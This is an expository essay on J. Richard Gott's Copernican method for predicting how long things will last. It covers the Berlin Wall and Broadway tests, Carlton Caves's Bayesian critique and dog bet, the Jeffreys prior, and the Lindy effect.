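# William Poundstone on J. Richard Gott's Copernican Method of Prediction

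## The Berlin Wall and the rule Gott drew from it

The Copernican method estimates how long something will last using only how long it has lasted already. J. Richard Gott III, a Princeton astrophysicist, published it in *Nature* in May 1993. Its most contested use is to forecast how long humanity will survive, a kind of reasoning philosophers call the doomsday argument. William Poundstone, an American journalist, explained the method to general readers and defended it in *The Doomsday Calculation* (2019), published in Britain as *How to Predict Everything*.

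In *A math equation that predicts the end of humanity*, an essay for Vox, Poundstone (2019) recalls that he first found Gott's idea absurd, because a prediction ought to rest on data and this one seemed to rest on mathematics alone. In his FAQ on *The Doomsday Calculation*, he says he had expected a classic paradox with a hidden mistake, but now thinks that Gott's version contains no "error" and that, given its "modest assumptions", its predictions are valid statements of probability. He concedes that the critics outnumber the supporters. Much of the critics' disagreement is over how modest those assumptions are.

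### A summer visit in 1969

In the summer of 1969, Gott toured Europe after graduating from Harvard and before starting graduate work at Princeton. In *A grim reckoning*, an article for New Scientist, Gott (1997) describes standing at the Berlin Wall at the height of the Cold War and wondering how long the Wall would last. It was then eight years old. He had no special knowledge of East-West relations, so he looked for a way to make an estimate without it.

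Gott started from the premise that the date of his visit had nothing to do with the Wall's history. He had not come to see it built or pulled down. In *Predicting Future Duration from Present Age* (2000), an attack on the method, the physicist Carlton Caves reprints what Gott told the science writer Timothy Ferris for the New Yorker article *How to Predict Everything* (1999). Gott said he was seeing Europe on five dollars a day and looked at the Wall because it happened to be there. His visit was therefore as likely to fall in one part of the Wall's life as in any other part of the same length.

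A visit at a random moment has a 50% chance of falling in the middle half of the Wall's life. At the start of that half, one quarter of the Wall's life is past and three quarters are to come, so its future is three times as long as its past. At the end, three quarters are past and one quarter remains, so its future is a third as long as its past. Any moment in between gives a ratio between these two. There was therefore a 50% probability that the Wall would stand for another one third to three times its present age. It was 8 years old, so that meant another 2⅔ to 24 years. Gott told a friend this prediction before they left the Wall.

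The Wall came down in November 1989, 20 years later, after standing for 28 years. Gott had seen it 8/28, or about 29%, of the way through its life, only just inside the middle half. If it had stood for another four years or so, his prediction would have failed.

### The general rule

The reasoning has nothing to do with walls. Call the present age of a thing tp and its future duration tf, so that its whole life is tp + tf, and let r be the fraction of that life already over:

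r = tp / (tp + tf)

An observer who arrives at a random moment is equally likely to find any value of r between 0 and 1. Gott uses the name "delta-t argument" for the reasoning that follows from this. The philosophers Monton and Kierland set out its algebra in similar terms in *How to Predict Future Duration from Present Age*.

Suppose someone wants to know the probability that the thing will last at least Y times its present age from now on. That happens when tf ≥ Y·tp. Add tp to both sides and the condition becomes tp + tf ≥ (1 + Y)·tp, which is the same as r ≤ 1/(1 + Y). A number that is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1 has a probability of exactly 1/(1 + Y) of lying below 1/(1 + Y). So:

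P(tf ≥ Y·tp) = 1/(1 + Y)

Under Gott's rule, the probability that a thing's future will be at least Y times as long as its past is 1/(Y + 1). Setting Y to 1 gives even odds that it will last as long again as it already has. The Wall was 8 years old in 1969, so it had even odds of standing until 1977. It actually stood for another 20 years, or 2.5 times 8, and the rule gave it one chance in 3.5, or 29%, of lasting at least that long. It had about one chance in a hundred of standing for another 800 years. The probability shrinks so slowly as Y grows that the average future duration is infinite, so only medians and ranges make sense.

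The chance that something's future duration will be between a and b times its present age is 1/(1 + a) − 1/(1 + b). For a = 1/3 and b = 3, this is 3/4 − 1/4, or the 50% chance in Gott's Berlin Wall prediction.

When Gott wrote up the method for *Nature*, he replaced the middle half with the middle 95%, the confidence level scientists usually ask for. This leaves out the first and last fortieths (2.5% each) of the thing's life. When one fortieth has passed, thirty-nine fortieths remain, so the future is 39 times as long as the past. When thirty-nine fortieths have passed, the future is 1/39 as long as the past. The 95% range for the remaining life is therefore 1/39 to 39 times the present age.

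For the Wall in 1969, the 95% range is 0.21 to 312 more years, which puts its fall between the autumn of that year and 2281. The top of a 95% range is always 1,521 times the bottom, whatever the method is applied to. A range that wide is seldom wrong, but it is also too wide to have helped anyone governing West Berlin make plans. The 50% range was narrow enough to be interesting, but it had an even chance of being wrong.

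### From places to moments

Gott takes his one assumption from astronomy. Copernicus argued in the sixteenth century that the Earth goes round the Sun, and his successors later treated the Sun as an ordinary star in an ordinary galaxy. In the mid-twentieth century, the cosmologist Hermann Bondi coined the term "Copernican principle" for the assumption that the Earth has no central or favoured position.

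The Copernican principle has been useful in cosmology. Edwin Hubble observed roughly equal numbers of galaxies receding from us in every direction, so it looked as though our galaxy sat at the centre of an explosion. Cosmologists concluded instead that observers in every galaxy would see the same thing. Gott explains that the principle works because only a few of the places where an observer could be are special, so any given observer is probably in an ordinary one.

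He then applies the same counting to moments. Only a small part of anything's life is close to its beginning or end, so a person who turns up for unrelated reasons will probably turn up at some other time. Ferris reports a more everyday example of his, about shoppers who always seem to end up in the longest line at the supermarket. The longest line holds the most people, so a shopper with nothing special about him is more likely to be in it than in any other line.

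Cosmologists had tried before to extend the Copernican principle to time. Bondi and Thomas Gold assumed that the universe looks the same at every time as well as from every place, but there is strong evidence that it has changed enormously since the Big Bang. Gott assumes much less, only that the observer's arrival has no connection with the start or end of the thing observed. That is easy to grant for a student who saw the Berlin Wall on a summer holiday in 1969, but anyone using the method has to check it again for each new case.

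### The *Nature* paper and the limits Gott set

In "Implications of the Copernican Principle for Our Future Prospects", published on 27 May 1993, Gott argued that a person who assumes only that he is a random intelligent observer can put 95% limits on the lifetime of the human species. This claim made the news. A Science Musings column of 7 June 1993, *Astrophysicist's apocalyptic ideas are 95% meaningless*, quotes the Associated Press headline, which began "Repent, The End of the World May be Nearer Than You Think".

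Gott accompanied this claim with a handful of smaller examples, including the Wall and Stonehenge. He had also first seen Stonehenge in 1969, when by his figures it was about 3,868 years old. The 95% range gives it at least another 99 years and at most about 151,000, so the prediction will fail only if Stonehenge disappears before 2068 or is still there after about the year 152,800. He also applied the rule to the Soviet Union and to *Nature* itself, founded in 1869, for which the range is roughly 3 to 4,800 more years. Human spaceflight was then 32 years old, and he gave it between 10 months and 1,248 years more. The Wall and the Soviet Union were already gone when the paper came out, and the upper limits of the remaining predictions were too distant for any reader to live to see them tested.

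Gott has also said where he would not use the rule. A wedding guest should not use it to forecast the marriage, because the guests are there to witness its beginning. The rule can be applied to the same marriage on a later day chosen for reasons unrelated to the couple. Gott invited readers of New Scientist to try the formula on their own relationships, since the day the magazine arrived had nothing to do with them. He also excludes the universe as a whole, because intelligent observers appeared only long after the Big Bang and so cannot be sampling its history at random.

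Gott says that when the pattern of lifetimes is known, as it is for people, statistics on those who have already died will predict a lifespan better than his formula. Monton and Kierland point to his remarks on radioactive decay, where anyone who knows the decay rate can ignore the particle's age. Gott (2007), in *Longevity of the Human Spaceflight Program*, compares the rule to a telescope that locates an X-ray source somewhere inside a large box on the sky. If a better telescope later finds the source inside a smaller box, the first telescope was still right, but less precise.

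That comparison fairly reflects the rule's hit rate over many cases, but it is less fair when applied to a single case that someone knows more about. Monton and Kierland imagine a lecturer who passes a colleague's classroom when the class is well under way and knows that it will soon be over. Under Gott's rule, there is an even chance that the class will run for at least as long again as it already has, but the lecturer would be foolish to accept those odds.

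Commentators disagree about how firmly Gott holds to these limits. Caves reads him as proposing a universal rule that applies whatever else one knows, and objects that this discards scientific inquiry. Monton and Kierland call that reading uncharitable, since Gott says that real data take precedence. The texts support them, as the New Scientist article states that the formula is most useful where no such data exist. Still, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2002), in *The Doomsday Argument*, has a point when he complains that Gott never explains in detail when the method applies, and that his examples suggest he would apply it very widely.

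### Prior and posterior

Much of the argument about the rule depends on Bayes' theorem, which the Berlin story leaves out. The theorem, named after the eighteenth-century minister Thomas Bayes, relates the probability someone gives to a hypothesis before taking an observation into account (the prior) to the probability afterwards (the posterior). To calculate the posteriors, one multiplies each hypothesis's prior by its likelihood, which is the probability of the observation if that hypothesis were true, and then scales the results so that they add up to 1.

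Gott gives an example adapted from the philosopher John Leslie. One urn holds balls numbered 1 to 10, and another holds balls numbered 1 to 1,000. Someone picks an urn at random, draws a ball from it without looking at the rest, and gets number 7. The prior probability of each urn is one half. The likelihood of drawing a 7 is 1/10 from the small urn and 1/1,000 from the large one. Multiplying each prior by its likelihood gives 0.05 and 0.0005, a ratio of 100 to 1, so the posterior probability of the small urn is 100/101, or about 99%.

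Suppose instead that the urn comes from a storeroom with one small urn and a thousand large ones. The likelihoods are the same as before, but the prior odds of the small urn are now 1 to 1,000. Drawing a 7, which made the small urn nearly certain in the earlier case, now raises its odds only to 1 to 10, or a probability of about 9%.

The number on the ball stands for the Wall's age, and the number of balls in the urn stands for its total lifetime. A low number is evidence for a short life, but the strength of that evidence​​ has to be weighed against the prior, meaning how likely different lifetimes seemed beforehand. Gott used no prior in 1969, and Monton and Kierland observe that his 1993 paper did not mention one either. He supplied one in 1994, in reply to a critic. Caves's objection starts from the lack of a prior, since Gott already knew that the Wall was eight years old when he made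 his estimate.

### What one hit is worth

Popular accounts often treat Gott's prediction about the Wall as evidence for his method. Scientific American's *Can math predict the end of humanity?* introduces it as part of a "track record of successful predictions". Bayes' theorem can be used to measure how strong that evidence is.

If Gott's rule is sound, the Wall had a 50% chance of falling inside his window of 1972 to 1993. A rival forecaster who thought the Wall all but permanent might have given it a 10% chance of falling in those years. Its fall within the window shifts the odds between the two forecasters five to one in Gott's favour. Another rival, who thought the division of Berlin could hardly outlast a generation, might have given the same window 90%, and the Wall's fall then shifts the odds almost two to one in that rival's favour. It doesn't change the odds between Gott and someone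 who tossed a coin over whether the Wall would fall in the window.

The way the story reached the public further weakens it as evidence. Gott made the prediction to a friend in 1969 and published it in 1993, four years after the Wall had gone. Ferris reports that its success spurred him to write up the method. This can distort the evidence even if everyone involved is honest. If a hundred students had made similar guesses about a hundred different landmarks that summer, about half would have been wrong even if the rule were sound. Those students would have had little reason to write to *Nature*, so readers would have heard only about successes and learned very little from them about whether the rule works.

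The episode does show that the method can produce a forecast with specific dates from very little information, and that this forecast could have failed. Testing whether 50% ranges are right half the time, and 95% ranges 95% of the time, requires many predictions written down before anyone knows the outcomes. Gott started such a test on the day his paper came out, using the plays and musicals then running in New York.

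## Broadway shows and the rule's record of predictions

To test his rule, Gott went through the theatre listings in the New Yorker on 27 May 1993 and found 44 plays and musicals open on and off Broadway. He telephoned each theatre to ask how long its show had been running, worked out the 95% range for the rest of the run, from 1/39 to 39 times the length of the run so far, and waited for the shows to close. Because he had taken every show in the listings on a date set by his publisher, he could not pick out the successes afterwards, as people inevitably do with stories like that of the Berlin Wall.

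By the summer of 1999, 36 of the shows had closed, all within their ranges, and Gott told Ferris that he was "batting a thousand". In his 2007 paper on human spaceflight, Gott reported that 40 had closed, again all within their ranges, and four were still running. He gave figures for five of the closed shows, which yield the ranges and ratios below.

| Show | Age on 27 May 1993 (days) | 95% range for the rest of the run (days) | Actual further run (days) | Further run divided by age |
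|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Marisol* | 7 | 0.2 to 273 | 10 | 1.4 |
| *Kiss of the Spider Woman* | 24 | 0.6 to 936 | 765 | 31.9 |
| *Oleanna* | 226 | 5.8 to 8,814 | 234 | 1.0 |
| *Miss Saigon* | 777 | 20 to 30,303 | 2,803 | 3.6 |
| *Cats* | 3,885 | 100 to 151,515 | 2,663 | 0.7 |

*Kiss of the Spider Woman* came closest to a miss, since another six months on stage would have taken it past its predicted upper limit. *Cats* had about 415 years to go before reaching its own limit. Gott also responded to the show's slogan, "Now and Forever". If *Cats* really ran forever, nearly everyone who ever saw it would find it almost as old as the universe, and the audiences of 1993 did not.

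Gott's paper does not name the four undecided shows, but *The Phantom of the Opera* must have been one of them, because it had been playing on Broadway since 26 January 1988. Its 13,981st and last performance was on 16 April 2023 (Fassler, 2023, *"The Phantom's" Final Bow*). The show was 1,948 days old when Gott made his predictions and lasted another 10,916 days, or 5.6 times its age. The rule's upper limit for the remaining run was 208 years. The pandemic shut the show from March 2020 to October 2021, but the prediction is correct whether the run is taken to have ended in 2020 or 2023.

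*The Lindy Effect* (Ord 2023) reports that 42 of the 44 shows had closed by 2016, all within their predicted ranges. *Phantom* has since closed within its range too, bringing the total to 43. The last show had passed its lower limit by 2007, so its prediction can now fail only if the show runs too long. For that to happen by December 2026, the show would have to have been less than about ten months old in May 1993.

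A perfect score is less impressive than it sounds. If each prediction has a 95% chance of success and the shows are independent, the chance of 40 hits out of 40 is 0.95^40, or about 13%. Two misses would have been more typical. A perfect score is compatible with the advertised 95%, but it fits a success rate of 99% better, since that rate would produce 40 hits out of 40 about two times in three. The shows were also not really independent, because they competed for the same audiences in the same city.

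### World leaders, a royal marriage and the White Sox

Gott later tested the rule on a larger sample, the 313 heads of state and government of independent countries who were in power on 27 May 1993, when his paper was published. Assuming that no leader would stay in office past the age of 100, he counted 295 hits, 17 misses and one undecided case. The success rate among the 312 decided cases was 94.55%. A true rate of 95% would produce 15 or 16 misses, so 17 is close to the expected number. Gott compiled the results long afterwards, but the paper's publication date had already determined which leaders were in the sample.

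Elizabeth II, one of the 313, had reigned for 15,086 days on the test date. Under Gott's rule, she would reign for between 386 and 588,354 more days, the latter being over 1,600 years. Gott counted her as a success while she was still on the throne, since she had passed the lower limit and was unlikely to reach the upper one. She died on 8 September 2022, 10,696 days after the test date. That is 0.71 times the length of her reign up to then, so the much narrower 50% range, from one third to three times the present age, would also have been right.

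In September 1993 Landsberg, Dewynne and Please used Gott's formula in *Nature* to forecast how long the Conservatives, then 14 years in power, would continue to govern Britain. Their 95% range was 4.3 months to 546 years. The Conservatives lost office 3.6 years later, on 2 May 1997.

Gott's example of a marriage is that of Prince Charles and Princess Diana, then the best known in the world. They had been married for 11.8 years when his paper came out and divorced 3.26 years later, well within a factor of 39. Gott offered the example as an illustration after the divorce. It is an awkward one because the couple had publicly separated in December 1992. The rule gave them even odds of staying married into 2005, and anyone who read a newspaper in May 1993 could have made a better forecast.

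James Glanz (2000) gives a first-hand account of the baseball prediction in *Point, Counterpoint and the Duration of Everything*. He recalls asking Gott in 1996 when the Chicago White Sox would next win the World Series, which they had last won in 1917. Gott gave 95% odds that they would not win in the next two years but would win before the year 5077, if the team still existed then. Glanz, a fan, thought this "awfully wide" and left it out of the paper for four years. The White Sox won in 2005.

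Gott counts that as a success, and it was one by the terms he set. But the same rule gave the White Sox only about a 10% chance of winning within nine years and a 50% chance of winning by 2075. If each of baseball's thirty or so teams had an equal chance every season, the White Sox's chance of a title by 2005 would have been more than 25%. Caves told Glanz that the length of players' careers, changes of ownership and the fortunes of rival teams all pointed to a win well before 5077.

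### Being right and being informative

Caves thinks the wide ranges hide how bad the predictions are. He imagines a stranger who knocks at the wrong door and learns that a woman he meets there is turning fifty. The 95% range gives her between 1.28 and 1,950 more years. The prediction looks safe because she will certainly die before the upper limit. But the same formula gives her a 50% chance of living past 100 and a one-in-three chance of living past 150, and few people would bet on either. Gott had applied the rule to himself at age 46.3, which gave an upper limit of 1,806 more years, and remarked that the prediction would prove correct if he failed to reach it.

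Gott replies to the objection about width with the comparison to the X-ray telescope, which he illustrates with Bill Clinton, who had been president for 127 days. The rule gave Clinton between 3 and 4,953 more days in office. The record of earlier presidents narrowed that to between 72 and 4,295. Gott then added the constitutional limit of two terms and the past rates of re-election, death, resignation and impeachment, which narrowed it to between 226 and 2,796. Clinton left office 2,795 days later. All three ranges were right, but the top of the first was 1,521 times the bottom before rounding, while the top of the last was about 12 times the bottom.

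This is a good answer to the charge that the rule is wrong about Clinton. It does not help much with the woman at the birthday party, because there Caves objects to the odds the rule assigns within the range. Testing those odds requires a narrower prediction, and the 50% range is the obvious choice because it should fail half the time.

Gott's 2007 paper, together with the date of the Queen's death, has enough figures to score the 50% range in fifteen cases, and *Phantom* makes sixteen. Six fell inside the range: *Marisol*, *Oleanna*, *Cats*, Elizabeth II, her prime minister John Major, and Saddam Hussein. Ten fell outside, including *Miss Saigon*, Clinton, the Conservative government, the royal marriage and the White Sox. Sixteen tosses of a fair coin give six or fewer heads about 23% of the time, so this result is no evidence against the rule. It is also a weak test, because Gott picked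 most of these cases for their fame and some of them overlap, since Major and his party left office together. Anyone with his full list of opening and closing dates could test the rule properly on the 44 shows.

Even a much longer run of successes would show less than it seems to, for a reason Ord points out. Suppose every show in a city runs for exactly one year and openings are spread evenly over the calendar. On any date, about 95% of the shows are in the middle 95% of their runs, so Gott's ranges will be right about 95% of the time, even though everyone in the city knows when each show will close. The hit rate comes from counting all the shows running on an ordinary date, and it would be the same whatever pattern their lifetimes followed.

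Ord makes the point with human lives. Suppose someone estimates each person's remaining years once in every year of that person's life, and always answers with the person's present age. A child of 10 gets 10 more years and a woman of 80 gets 80 more. Half of these estimates turn out too low and half too high, so they are balanced, but most are much too low or much too high. A life table gives estimates that are just as balanced and much closer to the truth. Statisticians call this balance calibration, and Gott's record is good evidence that his rule has it. Gott calculated from world population tables that the 95% range should hold for 96% of the people alive in 1993.

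In his FAQ, Poundstone cites Gott's predictions about Broadway runs, the Berlin Wall and celebrity marriages as a sign that the idea has uses beyond predicting the end of the world. He defends the predictions as valid by pointing to their modest assumptions rather than by counting how many came true. This is the stronger defense, because if the moment of observation is random, the predictions will succeed at the expected rate. The dispute should therefore be about whether the moment is random and what else the observer knows.

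### The Lindy effect

The idea that a show's past can help predict its future was circulating on Broadway before Gott telephoned any theatres. In 1964 the journalist Albert Goldman published an article in The New Republic called "Lindy's Law", after Lindy's, a delicatessen where show people met to discuss the latest hits and flops. His law tied a television comedian's life expectancy to the amount of his exposure. *Lindy's Law and the Longevity of Scientific Theories* (2025) points out that Goldman advised comedians to conserve their resources. A performer who rationed his appearances would last longer than one who gave everything early.

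The mathematician Benoît Mandelbrot reused the name in 1982 but more or less reversed the point. In his version, a person will on average go on to produce as much as he has produced so far. Nassim Taleb, in *Antifragile* (2012), extended this to anything without a natural limit on its life, such as a technology or an idea. A book that has been in print for forty years can be expected to stay in print for another forty, and if it lasts ten more years, it can then be expected to last another fifty. Taleb drew heavily on Gott for this. According to Ord, Gott does not mention Lindy.

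The two ideas are close enough that people often treat them as one, but they differ in a way that matters for forecasting. Write T for a thing's whole life, so that T = tp + tf. For any t greater than the present age, Gott's rule then becomes

P(T ≥ t) = tp / t

Mathematicians call this a power law with exponent 1, because the probability is inversely proportional to the first power of t. The median future duration equals the present age.

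The mean future duration is infinite. It equals the area under the curve beyond tp. The stretch from tp to 2tp adds 0.69 times the present age to that area. The stretch from 2tp to 4tp is twice as long and half as high, so it adds the same amount. Every later doubling does too, so the total grows without limit.

Mandelbrot and Taleb want the average future to equal the age, and for that the probability has to fall faster:

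P(T ≥ t) = (tp / t)²

With an exponent of 2, the mean future lifetime equals the present age, tp, but the median is only 0.41 times that age. Gott's rule gives Taleb's forty-year-old book a 50% chance of another forty years in print. An exponent of 2 gives it a 25% chance, and even odds of lasting about 17 more years. Ord observes that the mean and the median cannot both equal the age, so anyone who treats the Lindy effect as an exact law has to choose which one it describes.

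Researchers who choose the mean rule out Gott's version. *Technosignatures longevity and Lindy's law* (2024), which applies the effect to signals from alien technology, assumes that the average future is a fixed multiple a of the age and derives a power law from it. In the notation used here, the exponent is 1 + 1/a, which is above 1 for every finite a, while Gott's rule has an exponent of exactly 1. Ord prefers the median because it allows any exponent above zero, but he warns against trusting the far tail of such a curve. The tail depends on durations far longer than any in the data, and some new cause of death could cut them short. This problem affects the upper limit of a 95% range more than the median.

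Why should old things last longer at all? Taleb's explanation is that some things grow stronger under stress. Ord shows that they needn't. Suppose a thing has a fixed chance of ending in each unit of time, its hazard rate, but nobody knows what the rate is. If every rate k from zero up to some maximum K is equally likely, the overall chance of surviving to time t is the average of e^(−kt) across those rates:

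S(t) = (1 − e^(−Kt)) / (Kt)

When t is large, this is very nearly 1/(Kt). The chance that something that has reached age tp will reach age t is then tp/t, which is Gott's rule again. Its hazard rate has not changed, and its survival is evidence that the rate was low all along. The same arithmetic works for a population in which the rates really do differ, such as a season's Broadway shows, where the flops close first and the hits remain.

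Some evidence from politics suggests that age does help predict how much longer something will last. Henry Bienen and Nicolas van de Walle studied 2,256 world leaders and concluded, in a passage Gott quotes, that time already spent in power predicted a leader's remaining time better than any other variable they examined. This is a stronger finding than Gott's own 94.55% because it means that long-serving leaders tend to last longer than new ones, which calibration alone could not have shown.

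Poundstone's FAQ doesn't mention Lindy, but an example in his book illustrates much the same idea. He asks the reader to imagine meeting two couples at an event, knowing only that one has been together for a year and the other for ten. Gott's rule gives the first couple even odds of lasting another year and the second even odds of lasting another ten. If their futures are independent, the rule implies about an 83% chance that the ten-year couple will outlast the other. This prediction is more useful than most in Gott's record because it leads to a definite choice between two options.

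The example works because nobody has a table of how love affairs end for these particular couples. Taleb would confine such reasoning to things that do not perish, but Ord finds that it also applies to some animals. Many insects, frogs and rodents die at the highest rate when young, so for much of their lives the older ones can expect more remaining time than the younger ones. In people, the risk of death climbs exponentially in later life, fast enough to outweigh any evidence of toughness that a long life provides.

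## Caves's bet on old dogs and what the rule assumes

Dogs also become more likely to die as they age, and their lives are short enough for two physicists to settle a bet on them. In the autumn of 1999, Carlton Caves e-mailed everyone in his department at the University of New Mexico to ask about their pet dogs. From the replies, he compiled a list of 24 dogs with their names, breeds, birth dates and owners. He had the list notarized and put it in his personnel file that December.

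Six of the dogs were over ten years old. Under Gott's rule, each had an even chance of living to twice its age. Caves offered Gott 2:1 odds on each dog. Caves would pay Gott $2,000 if the dog reached twice its age, and Gott would pay Caves $1,000 if it did not.

Anyone who believed the rule should have liked these terms. The average gain per dog was half of $2,000 minus half of $1,000, or $500, for a total of $3,000 for all six. Caves gave the total as $6,000 in a 2000 paper and corrected it in a second paper in 2008. Gott would have lost money overall only if fewer than two dogs reached the target, and under his rule, the chance of that was 7/64, or about 11%.

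Gott declined. Physics World's *Life, longevity, and a $6000 bet* (2000) quotes his reason: "I don't do bets." In May and June 2008 Caves contacted the owners and learned that all six dogs had died. None of them could have reached twice its age at the time of the offer before December 2009, so Caves would have won every bet and collected $6,000.

### A random dog and an old dog

Gott also replied that Caves had chosen the dogs unfairly. He said the rule applies to a dog picked at random from the list, or to all 24 together, but not to the oldest or youngest, which are "special by definition". When he checked in April 2000, all 24 were still alive and had passed the lower limits of their 95% ranges. Gott calculated that only two puppies, Brandy and Koko, could outlive their upper limits without breaking the record for the oldest dog, 29.4 years. His ranges would therefore be right for at least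 22 of the 24, or 92%.

The doubtful cases were puppies because the rule gives a young dog an upper limit that it may well outlive. For a three-month-old puppy the limit is age ten, and many dogs live longer than that. Gott had noticed the same pattern in people. His 95% range succeeds most often for the middle-aged and less often for the very young and very old, so anyone who knows the ages on such a list can guess where the rule will fail.

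Like Ord's city of one-year shows, a simplified kennel illustrates how the rule can be right about a group and wrong about every member. Suppose all dogs live exactly 12 years, and the kennel has 24 dogs with ages spread evenly from birth to 12. Only the twelve dogs under six will reach twice their present age. Gott's rule gives each dog an even chance of doing so, and half of them do. But no individual dog has an even chance, so a gambler who knows their ages can win every bet by backing the young dogs and betting against the old ones.

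Caves accepts that the rule works for a dog of unknown age. But without knowing the age, an owner can't turn "twice its present age" into a date, so the prediction is of no use to them. Gott became famous for predictions about individual things whose ages he knew, such as the Berlin Wall or *Nature*. He also wrote that the rule should work for a reader's own dog, because that dog is unlikely to be special. Most owners know roughly how old their dog is, and the owner of a twelve-year-old dog should not expect it to have a 50% chance of reaching 24.

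Gott could have given a better answer, that nobody should use his rule on dogs. He says that statistics on past lifespans beat his formula wherever they exist, and they exist for dogs. On that view, the six deaths are no evidence against the rule. His complaint about choosing dogs by age is weaker. The rule takes only age into account, so if it gives the right odds for a thing of known age, it must give them for old dogs as well as young ones.

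### What knowing the age does

Caves asked what a person must already believe about lifetimes for Gott's rule to follow. An imaginary town where two shops open every day illustrates his algebra. One shop will last exactly one year and the other exactly ten, and a visitor cannot tell them apart.

On any given day, 365 of the short-lived shops and 3,650 of the long-lived ones are open. A visitor who picks an open shop at random therefore has a 10/11 chance of entering a long-lived one, although only half of all new shops are long-lived. Things that last longer are more likely to be found at a random moment because they exist for more of the time.

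The visitor then learns that the shop opened six months ago. Two shops opened on that day, one of each kind, and both are still open. The chance that this one is long-lived is now 1/2, just as it was for a new shop. There are ten times as many long-lived shops, but each is only a tenth as likely to be six months old, so the two effects cancel. If the shop is instead two years old, it must be long-lived.

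The same cancellation happens with any mixture of lifetimes. Let w(T) be the prior for the total duration T among all the things that ever begin. Among those in progress at a random moment, durations occur in proportion to T × w(T). Given T, the present age is equally likely to be anything from 0 to T, so its likelihood is 1/T. The posterior is then proportional to

T × w(T) × 1/T = w(T), for T ≥ tp

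and is zero for any shorter T. Learning the age cuts off the prior below that age and leaves the rest in the same proportions. If S(t) is the prior probability of lasting at least to age t, then

P(tf ≥ Y·tp, given tp) = S((1 + Y)·tp) / S(tp)

The randomness of the visit has dropped out altogether. Someone who had watched the shop since its opening day would make the same forecast.

Caves tries Gott's rule on two cases with known lifetimes. In the first, kidnappers drug a prisoner and start a timer that will release poison gas after 30 minutes. The prisoner wakes to find that the timer has been running for 20 minutes. Gott's rule gives a two-in-three chance of at least ten more minutes and an upper limit of 13 hours, but the prisoner knows that exactly ten minutes remain. If he had heard the ticking without seeing the dial, he could reasonably have considered every point in the half-hour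 equally likely, but he can read the actual point from the dial.

The other case is an excited atom with an average lifetime of 20 minutes. Its chance of decaying in the next minute never changes, so its age is irrelevant. If it has already lasted 15 minutes, Gott's rule gives it a 20% chance of lasting at least another hour. The true figure is e⁻³, or about 5%.

By this reasoning, Gott's argument at the Berlin Wall would have been sound if he had not known when the Wall was built. Since he did know, he should have started with his earlier opinion of how long such a barrier might stand, ruled out every lifetime under eight years and scaled up the remaining probabilities.

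### A world without time scales

One prior does turn Caves's formula into Gott's rule. The ratio S((1 + Y)·tp) / S(tp) equals 1/(1 + Y) for every age only if S(t) is proportional to 1/t. The corresponding density is

w(T) ∝ 1/T²

Under this prior, the share of things that survive to a given age halves whenever the age doubles, at every scale from seconds to billions of years, so no lifespan is typical. A thing's risk of ending is inversely proportional to its age, so it is about 1% a year for something a century old and 0.1% a year for something a millennium old. Caves concludes that the rule is the best available forecast when a person can identify no time scale for the thing, and that its use is justified only in that case.

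He thinks most of Gott's examples fail that test. The people who run an institution change over about thirty years, and erosion wears down monuments. For *Nature*, then 123 years old, Gott's rule gave a 50% chance of lasting another 123 years and a 20% chance of lasting another 492. Caves tried a constant risk of 1/60 a year, which sets a timescale of roughly one human lifetime, and got 13% and 0.03%. A compromise in which the risk falls with age, but more slowly than Gott's rule requires, gave 31% and 3%. He does not insist on either model, but they show how much the long-range odds depend on an unstated assumption in Gott's rule.

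Others reached the same objections independently. Bostrom notes in *The Doomsday Argument* that in 1997 he had published both the objection about the missing prior and the one about the neglected bias towards long-lasting things. *The doomsday argument and the number of possible observers* (Olum, 2000) applied similar reasoning to the survival of humanity.

Poundstone's book covers this criticism. According to Leon (2020), who reviewed it for the bookseller NHBS, Caves's point there is that Gott can leave out the prior only for processes with no characteristic duration, and that most real processes have one. Poundstone describes Gott's assumptions as modest, but assuming no knowledge of how long something usually lasts amounts to a definite claim about the odds, and for most familiar things that claim is false.

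### Buch's letter and the numbered tram

Caves was building on a letter by P. Buch that *Nature* printed in 1994. Buch objected that Gott could not get from a random visit to a forecast without a prior for the total duration. He also worked out which prior would be needed if the likelihood of the present age is 1/T. It is the Jeffreys prior, named after the British scientist Harold Jeffreys:

w(T) ∝ 1/T

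The prior behind Gott's rule treats a lifetime between 1 and 2 years as exactly as likely as one between 100 and 200. Multiplying this prior by the likelihood gives a posterior for the lifetime T that is proportional to 1/T² above the present age, and Gott's rule follows. Buch thought the prior unreasonable because its probabilities add up to infinity instead of 1. Gott replied that it was the appropriate "vague" prior for someone who knows nothing about the size of a quantity. Caves agrees with Gott that the infinite total is acceptable, since the posterior adds up to 1, but he objects that Buch and Gott both forgot the extra factor of T for long-lasting things.

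Gott supports his choice with a problem that Jeffreys published in 1939. A traveller changing trains in a foreign town, whose size he does not know, sees a tram numbered 100. If the town numbers its trams from 1 upwards, how many does it have? Jeffreys took the prior for the number of trams n to be 1/n. The likelihood of seeing number 100 is also 1/n, provided there are at least 100 trams. The result is

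P(n ≥ N) = 100/N

so the town has an even chance of having 200 trams or more, and a 10% chance of having 1,000 or more. This is Gott's rule with tram numbers in place of years.

The answer may change if the traveller sees the tram in his home town. Large towns have more residents, so a person's home town is likely to be larger than a town picked at random from a map. If the number of trams, n, is proportional to the population, this multiplies the prior by n, which cancels the 1/n likelihood of seeing a given tram. The traveller then learns from tram number 100 only that the town has at least 100 trams. Gott accepts this where data on town sizes supply the prior, but denies it for the vague prior.

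The Berlin Wall is like the home town in this respect, because a wall that stands for a century has many more visitors than one that stands for a decade. Whether that factor still needs to be added depends on what the prior describes. Suppose the visitor to the town of shops had even odds for the shops *open today*, rather than for all the shops that ever open. Those odds would already include the bias towards long-lived shops, and an age of six months would shift them ten to one in favour of the short-lived kind.

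Monton and Kierland's main reply to Caves is that Gott's prior is an opinion about things that exist now, and they see no reason why he may not start there. The two sides agree on the mathematics. If all the things that ever begin follow Caves's 1/T² prior, those in progress follow T × 1/T² = 1/T, which is the Jeffreys prior, as Caves points out. They still disagree about how often anyone is entitled to use the Jeffreys prior.

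### Two geysers

Monton and Kierland defend the rule by imagining a visitor to a geyser park who knows nothing about how long geysers erupt. A stopwatch beside one geyser shows that it has been erupting for ten minutes, and another has been erupting for years. The visitor would not be surprised if the first stopped within a few minutes, but if the second did, he would feel lucky to have seen it. It seems reasonable to expect the older geyser to last longer.

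Caves's formula can also give older things a longer expected future. In the town of shops, a two-year-old shop has a longer expected future than a six-month-old one, because only the long-lived kind reaches two years. The geyser example therefore shows that age can help predict how long something will last, but not that Gott's odds are correct. Monton and Kierland also accept that greater age can mean a shorter expected future, as it does for people past infancy.

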